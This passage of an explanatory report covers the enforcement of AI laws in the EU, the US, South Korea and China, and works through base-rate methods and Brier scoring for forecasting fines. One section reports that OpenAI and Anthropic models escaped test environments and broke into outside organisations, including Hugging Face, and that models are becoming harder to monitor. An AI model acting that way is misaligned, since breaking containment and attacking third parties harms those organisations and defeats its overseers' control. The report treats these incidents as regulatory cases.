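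- **26 August.** Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.
- **1 September.** The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog. Many outlets reported them that afternoon, including Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

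The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after it gained its powers. Under the DSA, the Commission took about seven weeks to send its first formal request to X in 2023.

In its requests, the AI Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It did not ask all such developers, because it had already been in close contact with some, Virkkunen told Euractiv. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

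The AI Office enforced the law proactively by comparing what providers had published with what the law requires. New York City's regulator had refused to do this systematically for audits of hiring tools. The AI Office's actions also matched its stated policy, since it sent copyright questions to the companies with which informal contact had failed.

#### Questions about the AI agents that escaped

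In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them further requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

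By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. These anonymous reports of a plan are weaker evidence than an opened case, but regulators' warnings about specific cases in preparation have usually come true within months.

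### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The main legal obstacle to those cases is the Act's research exemption. It generally covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases the first enforcement test for the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to them.

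People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument has some force, because providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, and loss of control is on the Commission's list of such risks. It would be stronger for a model that was already on sale. Stan describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship, so the exemption for work before release might not protect it. The companies can answer that the exemption covers testing, whichever model they test.

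If the companies' reading is right, the Commission could still pursue them for weak security or incomplete answers, but not for the escapes themselves. New York's hiring law shows how much a gap in scope can reduce enforcement, but employers there decide in private whether the law covers them, whereas the Commission already knows who the companies are and what happened. A court will rule on the companies' reading only if the Commission brings a case and a company appeals.

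### Early vigour or thin capacity?

Observers disagree about what the first four months mean.

Mätzler thinks the requests mark the end of a cooperative period and suggest that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documents ready. His firm sells services to those providers, so it benefits if they take enforcement seriously, but he has also seen the requests from the recipients' side. Virkkunen said in October that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies comply.

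Critics say the office is too small and the Commission too cautious. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) quotes Axel Voss, a member of the same party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, as saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. It also summarises a New York Times article, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that staff and budget constraints had hampered enforcement and that the Commission had yet to decide whether to step up regulation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a safety organisation that helped to write an open letter on enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few most capable developers.

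American pressure is another reason for caution. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the DMA in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. But the Commission did go ahead with the fine, which is evidence that the pressure has limits.

The two readings mostly predict different things. Regulators' eagerness to act after a public incident affects when the first case opens and against whom, while a shortage of staff limits how many cases follow and makes them slower. A forecaster can therefore accept much of both readings and expect one or two early cases, a long wait for decisions, and little attention to smaller providers.

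A case that opened this December would reach a fine in January 2028 if it moved as fast as Apple's under the DMA, and in December 2028 if it moved as slowly as X's under the DSA. Lawfare, which calls the DSA the closest precedent, notes that none of the early DSA cases led to a fine in the first year. Anyone forecasting a large fine in 2027 would need a reason to expect this case to move faster than both.

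The definition of enforcement matters here too. By the Manifold market's broad definition, the Act already had its first enforcement action in August.

#### Who can set off a case

Nobody can sue an AI company under the Act itself, but the AI Office has opened three channels for reports:

- Anyone can complain about an AI system that the office supervises.
- Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider.
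- People who work with a provider can report it as whistleblowers.

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that only whistleblowers can stay anonymous. Their channel may matter most, because employees can see whether a company tested a model properly and members of the public can't. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, employees are the AI Office's best "fire alarm." But complainants have less power over the AI Office than they have over a privacy authority under the GDPR.

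### State AI laws in the United States

Four states have passed the best-known general AI laws. Entries marked with an asterisk are less certain than the others.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Time to fix a breach first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, on AI in important decisions | Rewritten in May 2026*, starts 1 January 2027* | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | 60 days* |
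| Texas, on harmful uses of AI | In force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $12,000 per violation, or $200,000 if it cannot be fixed | 60 days |
| California, on the most advanced models | In force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, on the most advanced models | Signed December 2025, starts 1 January 2027* | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations* | None |

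Only the Texas and California laws could have led to a penalty by now, and neither has produced one that attracted wide attention. Under the Texas law, a company that repairs a breach within 60 days of a warning pays nothing, so there may be no public record of enforcement even if the attorney general sends many warnings. Likewise, the 30-day cure period in California's older privacy law ended most early cases without a penalty.

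California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this. A $1 million fine would matter little to a company with billions in revenue, but a public finding that it had ignored its own safety plan could hurt it more.

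Colorado has had the most difficult start. In May 2024, legislators passed a broad law against discrimination by AI, due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed it to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law. A forecaster who had read only the original text would have expected enforcement to be under way by now. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the law in his signing letter, an unusually clear context signal that it might change.

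Private lawsuits are likely under another California law, SB 243, though probably not as many as under the Illinois biometric law. SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets safety rules for companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, plus lawyers' fees. The same combination produced hundreds of lawsuits in Illinois, but SB 243, unlike the Illinois law, requires plaintiffs to have suffered an injury.

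#### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told other agencies to withhold some funding from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its direct effect depends on judges. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law, weeks before legislators there rewrote it.

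Even an unsuccessful challenge can delay enforcement, because state officials may wait for a ruling or legislators may soften the law to end the dispute. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, so a federal bill that only cancels state laws now looks less likely to pass. A deal that replaces them with federal rules remains possible. A forecast about a state law should include some chance that it will not survive in its present form.

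### South Korea: small fines after a grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the law.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, except perhaps in extreme cases such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. A fine in any other case is therefore unlikely before late January 2027, even if companies break the law.

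The statement, the timetable and the cap all suggest light enforcement. Promises of restraint have been more reliable than threats, and the ministry's main job is to promote the technology industry. But a low cap does not rule out many small fines, as Slovakia's record under the GDPR shows, so the number of fines after the grace period is much harder to predict than their size.

South Korea's privacy regulator has acted more quickly under its own law. In July 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, about $2,800, over a leak that exposed the data of 687 South Koreans. In February 2025 it had the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek removed from app stores in the country until the company changed how it handled personal data. The removal hurt DeepSeek far more than a fine of that size would have.

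### China: many orders, few fines

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement, working with several other agencies. Providers of chatbots and similar services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before offering them to the public. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered.

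The measures set no fines of their own. Regulators must use the penalties in older laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. If those laws don't cover a breach, officials can issue a warning, order a correction or suspend the service. An earlier draft included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final version dropped them.

A forecast of fines under the measures would therefore be close to zero by definition, even though enforcement is intense. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, regulators said they had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. Officials chose these figures to show success, and "dealt with" can mean anything from a warning to a shutdown. Even so, the figures suggest far more interventions than any other country has reported.

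Registration also shifts enforcement to before a product launches. A regulator that can refuse permission has less need to punish afterwards, so the useful measures of enforcement in China are refusals, delays and removals. Refusals and delays rarely become public, which makes the forecast for China the hardest to check.

### Older laws reached AI companies first

Most of the best-known official action against AI companies has come under laws that legislators wrote before chatbots were common.

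| Date | Authority | Company | Law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands | Clearview AI | GDPR | Fines of about €96 million |
| 2023–2024 | Italy | OpenAI | GDPR | ChatGPT blocked for about a month, then a €15 million fine that a Rome court annulled in March 2026* |
| 2024 | Texas | Pieces Technologies | Consumer protection law | Settlement without a penalty |
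| 2025 | Italy | Luka, maker of the chatbot Replika | GDPR | €5 million fine |
| August 2026 | European Commission | OpenAI | DSA | ChatGPT added to the list of the largest search engines |
| June and October 2026 | Florida, then eight other states | OpenAI | Older state laws | Lawsuits under way |

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police a tool to search them. The AI Act has banned building face databases this way since February 2025, but four European authorities had already fined the company under the GDPR. Similarly, before FOSTA, US prosecutors could already act against most of the websites it targeted.

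Italy blocked ChatGPT four months after its release, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The Italian authority already had its powers, staff and procedures, so enforcement under a new law is unlikely to be as fast. The court's later decision shows the risk of applying an old law to a new technology, although judges may also reject the first enforcement decisions under a new law.

The eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They mainly allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. The states did not need a special AI law to bring these claims, because consumer protection laws have long covered claims that a company misled people about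 a product's safety.

Texas shows why an attorney general might keep using an older law even after a new one takes effect. In 2024 the state accused Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, of exaggerating the software's accuracy. Texas could still bring that case under its consumer law, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The new AI law allows only slightly higher penalties for violations the company could have fixed, and it requires the state to wait 60 days before bringing a case.

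#### ChatGPT under two EU laws

The European Commission now has a similar choice with ChatGPT. Its designation as a very large search engine under the DSA brings extra duties four months later, including assessing the risks it creates for users and elections. DSA fines can reach 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's cap for model providers, and the Commission has already imposed several.

Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, regards the DSA as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, according to Uuk's October newsletter. But the DSA does not regulate how a company trains or tests a model, so the AI Act is still needed for an incident like the Hugging Face hack. She recommends that the teams enforcing the two laws share their risk assessments. If they do, documents obtained through an AI Act request could support a DSA case.

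### What older laws do to a forecast about one law

When officials can choose between laws, a forecast about one of them has to estimate both the chance that officials act at all and the chance that they use that law. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that an EU authority will fine a large AI company over its models or chatbots by the end of 2028. If it does, there is a 40% chance that the first such fine will come under the GDPR or the DSA instead of the AI Act. The chance of a first fine under the AI Act is then 30%. Considering only the AI Act would lead a company to underestimate its risk and a campaigner to underestimate how much regulators do.

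The answer also depends on how the forecaster words the question:

| Question | Answer in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has the Commission fined a provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act? | No |
| Has it used its formal powers under the Act? | Yes, since 24 August |
| Have European authorities fined an AI company over its use of data? | Yes, since 2022 |
| Have American states sued an AI company over a chatbot? | Yes, under older laws |

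Older laws do not always reduce enforcement under a new one. A privacy regulator that has investigated an AI company already understands its products, and in many countries the same regulator will enforce parts of the AI Act. Older laws probably reduce enforcement most where the new law has a lower cap, a cure period or an untested definition, as in Texas. They reduce it least where the new law covers conduct that no older law reaches, such as testing a model before release, but there the AI Act's research exemption also makes the Commission's powers most uncertain.

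## How can a forecast about an AI law be built and scored?

A forecaster can start from the record of similar laws, adjust for what is different this time, and score the forecast once its deadline has passed. This method gives about an 8% chance that the European Commission will fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act by the end of 2027. Based only on how long similar laws took to produce a first penalty, the chance would be 45%, but no comparable Commission case has moved from opening to fine fast enough to meet that deadline.

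The procedure has six steps:

1. Write a question with a deadline and a source that will settle it.
2. Write a rule for which past laws or cases count as comparable, before looking up their outcomes.
3. Calculate the base rate.
4. Adjust it for a few context signals, and note the size of each adjustment.
5. State one probability and record it with the date and the reasons.
6. Score it after the deadline.

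Steps 2 to 4 are a form of reference class forecasting, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) traces to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The method places a project among the outcomes of similar past projects instead of trying to predict the particular events that will affect it. Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum, and its members guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. The expert had known how similar teams had fared when he made his own guess, but had not used that knowledge.

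*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a version that corrects a first guess towards the average of the comparable cases. The correction depends on how well such guesses have matched outcomes before:

corrected estimate = average + correlation × (guess − average)

If comparable laws average 45%, the forecaster guesses 80%, and the correlation between guesses and outcomes is 0.3, the corrected estimate is 45 + 0.3 × 35, or about 56%. A forecaster with no record of past guesses has little reason to move far from the average.

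### Writing a question that someone else could settle

A usable question for the AI Act is: "Will the European Commission announce, by 31 December 2027, a decision fining a provider of a general-purpose AI model under Article 101 of the AI Act?" Article 101 contains the Commission's power to fine these providers, and the Commission's press releases would settle the question. The forecaster should decide the doubtful cases in advance:

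- A fine counts even if a court later reduces or annuls it.
- A fine for withholding information counts, because it comes under the same article.
- Binding commitments, preliminary findings and daily penalties for continued non-compliance do not count.
- Fines under the GDPR or the DSA do not count, and neither do fines by national authorities.

The answer to a forecasting question can depend on its deadline. Good Judgment Open (2023), a forecasting site, asked whether the EU would publish the AI Act in its Official Journal before 25 May 2024. The 40 participants' final forecast was 16%. The answer was no because the EU published the Act on 12 July, seven weeks after the deadline.

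A question should also stop taking forecasts before its deadline, or people can score well by waiting until the outcome is nearly certain. *Will the EU impose a Digital Markets Act fine during Q4 2025?* (skmmcj, 2025) closed to forecasts on 15 December, ahead of its 31 December deadline.

### Calculating the base rate

The base rate here comes from the twelve laws in the table of first-penalty lags. S(t), the Kaplan-Meier estimate, is the share of laws still without a penalty *t* months after they became enforceable. For a law that has gone *t* months without a penalty, the chance of one in the next *s* months is:

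P = 1 − S(t + s) / S(t)

Dividing by S(t) removes the laws that had already produced a penalty by month *t*. The Commission gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, so in early December *t* is 4. The deadline is 13 months away, so *s* is 13 and *t + s* is 17.

Of the 12 laws, 11 had no penalty after four months, so S(4) is 11/12. Five of those 11 had a penalty by month 17, so S(17) is 6/12 and P is 5/11, or 45%.

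The answer changes with the choice of laws and penalties:

| Comparison | S(4) | S(17) | Chance of a penalty by month 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve laws, any penalty | 0.92 | 0.50 | 45% |
| All twelve laws, penalties above €10 million | 1.00 | 0.74 | 26% |
| DSA and DMA only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| DSA, DMA and EU competition law | 1.00 | 0.67 | 33% |

The DSA and DMA are the closest matches, because the Commission enforces both against the largest companies. But two laws are too few to predict much about a third. When one of two laws has produced a fine, the 95% margin of error runs from about 1% to 99%. Adding EU competition law is defensible and lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%, because the Commission gained the power to fine companies under that law in 1962 but first used it in 1969.

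A forecaster who already knows the outcomes can reach almost any of these figures by choosing which laws to include. The forecaster therefore has to set the rule for inclusion before looking at the outcomes, for example "every law under which the Commission can fine companies a share of their turnover". Forecasters can no longer do this strictly for the DSA and DMA, because anyone who works on EU technology law knows how long the first fines under them took.

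### How an open investigation changes the estimate

A law's age is a rough guide to when a fine will come, but the age of a particular case is a better one because a fine has to follow an investigation. According to Stanciuc, the Commission had not opened a case against OpenAI or Anthropic by early December.

The European Commission publishes a dated list of its steps under the DSA. By 6 November 2026 it had opened 16 cases and imposed three fines.

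| Company | Months from opening to preliminary findings | Months from preliminary findings to fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| X | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| AliExpress | 15 | 13 | 28 |

Other cases have taken longer. The European Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements 31 months later, on 3 December 2026.

If the Commission opened an AI Act case in mid-December 2026, it would have twelve and a half months to impose a fine before the deadline. Twelve of the 16 DSA cases began long enough ago to show whether that is realistic, and none of them led to a fine so quickly. Zero out of twelve does not make a fast fine impossible. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

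(0 + 1) / (12 + 2) = 7%

DMA cases have moved slightly faster. The Commission fined Apple and Meta 12 months and 29 days after opening their cases. At that speed, an AI Act case would have had to open by 2 December 2026 to lead to a fine by the end of 2027.

News of an opened investigation should therefore barely raise a forecast for the end of 2027, but it matters much more for later deadlines. A case that opened in mid-December 2026 would be just over 24 months old at the end of 2028. Applying the Kaplan-Meier method to the DSA cases gives a 27% chance of a fine within 24 months. With two cases, one against each company, the chance of at least one fine would be 47% if the cases were independent. But both would depend on the same dispute about the Act's research exemption, so the chance lies between 27% and 47%.

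### Adjusting by judgement

The forecast for the end of 2027 starts at the 7% from the DSA cases. The adjustments in this table are judgements, and their sizes are not derived from data.

| Signal | Adjustment, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Both companies have disclosed the incidents, so the Commission has less to prove | +3 |
| A fine for withholding information could come faster than one for an unsafe model | +3 |
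| No case has opened yet, and the Commission may delay or accept commitments | −2 |
| The companies can rely on the research exemption, and older models have more time to comply | −3 |
| American trade pressure | 0 |
| Forecast | 8% |

Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). This extra time, which is easy to miss, does little to protect the largest companies' newest models, but it removes some simpler enforcement cases.

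Commitments can end a DSA case without a fine, as Peers explains, just as they can under the AI Act. The Commission accepted TikTok's commitments over one of its apps in August 2024, less than four months after opening the case. But AliExpress gave commitments in June 2025 and still received a fine 13 months later for other breaches.

Trade pressure is scored zero because the Commission has already fined an American company despite such pressure. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) describes the most recent example.

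Another forecaster could reasonably settle on 4% or 15%, but staying near 45% requires a reason to expect the first AI Act case to move faster than every DSA case so far.

The record should also say what would change the forecast. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to send a provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. At the pace of the Temu case, the quickest so far under the DSA, those findings would have to arrive by the end of February 2027. If they have not, a forecast of about 3% would be sensible from March. The record should keep the old figure next to the new one, because an overwritten forecast can't be scored.

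### Forecasting the size of the fine separately

The size of a fine is a separate question, and its base rate is the share of the legal maximum that regulators have used in past fines. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that Google's DMA fine consisted of €430 million for restrictions on app developers and €460 million for favouring its own services in search. These add two data points, each between 1.2% and 1.3% of the legal maximum, close to Apple's 1.4% and Meta's 1.3% the year before.

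Shares are now available for nine GDPR, DSA and DMA penalties, and the median share is about 3%. The table applies these shares to a provider with a turnover of €30 billion, whose fines under the AI Act are capped at €900 million.

| Share of the cap | Comparable fine | Fine for this provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | Google, DMA, app developers | €11 million |
| 3% | Google, GDPR | €27 million |
| 27% | Meta, GDPR | €243 million |
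| 45% | Uber, GDPR | €405 million |

A forecast of "€27 million, and probably between €11 million and €405 million" covers a wide range, but it is far more useful than the cap, which is 33 times the €27 million estimate.

The Commission may set fines as a share of turnover rather than as a share of the cap. The four DMA penalties were all between 0.12% and 0.14% of turnover, which would be €36 million to €42 million for this provider. Rates this similar could reflect a deliberate policy for early cases, which the Commission might also apply to the AI Act.

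Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made, including under codes of practice. A company that signed a code might therefore pay a smaller fine. The 3% cap in Article 101 also applies to providers that withhold information, although Lawfare gives a cap of 1% of turnover for them.

### Scoring with the Brier score

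The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

Suppose Anna relies on the lag table and gives a 45% chance of an AI Act fine by the end of 2027, while Ben gives 8%.

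| Outcome | Anna (45%) | Ben (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0.45² = 0.20 | 0.08² = 0.006 |
| Fine | 0.55² = 0.30 | 0.92² = 0.85 |

Ben scores much better than Anna if there is no fine and much worse if there is one. On average, Anna would beat Ben only if the true chance of a fine were above 26.5%, the midpoint between their forecasts.

Forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by stating the probability they believe. If Ben believes 8%, he expects an average score of 0.074 by saying so, 0.080 by rounding down to 0%, and 0.21 by moving up to Anna's 45%. A flat statement can also be scored, unlike a vague one. Forrester's prediction that the EU "will fine" an AI provider in 2025 scores 1 if "will" meant 100%, and 0.81 if it meant 90%.

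Final forecasts can make a crowd look better than it was. Good Judgment Open's 16% scores 0.026. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) wrote another question about the Act for the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecast there stood at 99% when the answer turned out to be yes, which scores 0.0001. Because the answer was nearly certain by then, Metaculus also scores the forecast at a fixed early moment, in this case three days after the question opened.

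The Brier score can test the lag table. For each of the 11 laws that had no penalty at month 4, a forecaster can use the other ten to estimate the chance of a penalty by month 17. The estimate is 40% for each of the five laws that did produce one and 50% for each of the six that did not. The average score is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The base rate alone therefore has no demonstrated skill over these 13 months, and any skill has to come from the signals or the progress of actual cases.

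### Why a handful of laws cannot establish calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. Testing this takes many forecasts.

Suppose someone gives ten AI laws a 30% chance each of producing a fine within two years. If the true chance is 30% and the laws are independent, there is a 92% chance that between one and five of them will produce a fine. If the true chance is 50%, the result will still fall in that range 62% of the time, so a test on ten laws would usually miss an error of 20 percentage points. Detecting an error of that size four times out of five would take about 45 forecasts.

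There aren't 45 comparable AI laws, but each law can supply several questions about whether the regulator will send a formal request, open a case, issue preliminary findings or impose a fine within one, two or three years. This also gives feedback much sooner. The answers are related, however, because if no case opens, there will be no preliminary findings or fine either. As a result, 45 questions about five laws provide much less information than 45 independent questions.

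### Public forecasts about the AI Act

The main forecasting sites don't appear to have an open question on whether the Commission will fine a model provider under the AI Act, so there is no current market price to compare with the 8%.

The closest existing question is the Manifold market on enforcement actions in 2026, which stood at 63% on 9 May. It counts formal requests for information, so the requests the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October should resolve it as a yes even without a fine. Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) asked whether the Commission would formally classify a model as posing systemic risk by the end of that year. Its 85 forecasters gave a 35% chance that November. Both questions concern steps that come well before a fine, so a high probability for either is weak evidence that a fine will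 follow.

### Where the method can fail

The comparable cases are few and depend on one another. The Commission opened four of the twelve older DSA cases on the same day, all against pornography sites. Counting those four as one leaves nine cases and raises the estimate from 7% to 9%. The same officials and courts shape both the DSA and the DMA, so a single ruling on how the Commission must run its investigations could speed up or delay all of its cases.

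Base rates tend to miss political shocks. The record of first-penalty lags, for example, contains nothing like the last-minute postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties. A forecaster can allow for such shocks by estimating their probability separately, with a larger allowance for longer forecasts. If there is a 10% chance each year that politicians suspend or severely weaken the rules for model providers, the 27% chance of a fine within two years falls to about 22%, while the 8% chance of one by the end of 2027 falls only to about 7%.

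Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose a respected forecaster puts the chance of a fine for incomplete answers at 30%, and AI companies respond by answering the Commission's requests in full. No fine follows, and the forecaster scores 0.09, worse than someone who said 5% and had no influence on the companies, even though the 30% forecast helped prevent the fine. A published forecast of weak enforcement could instead make a fine more likely, by making companies careless or by embarrassing the regulator into acting.

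Forecasters can reduce a forecast's influence on the outcome by sealing it until the deadline, but then the companies and campaigners who need it beforehand cannot use it. They can also publish conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a fine if a provider refuses a second request for information. A company that reads one can still change its behaviour, but if it complies, the condition is not met and the forecast is not scored.
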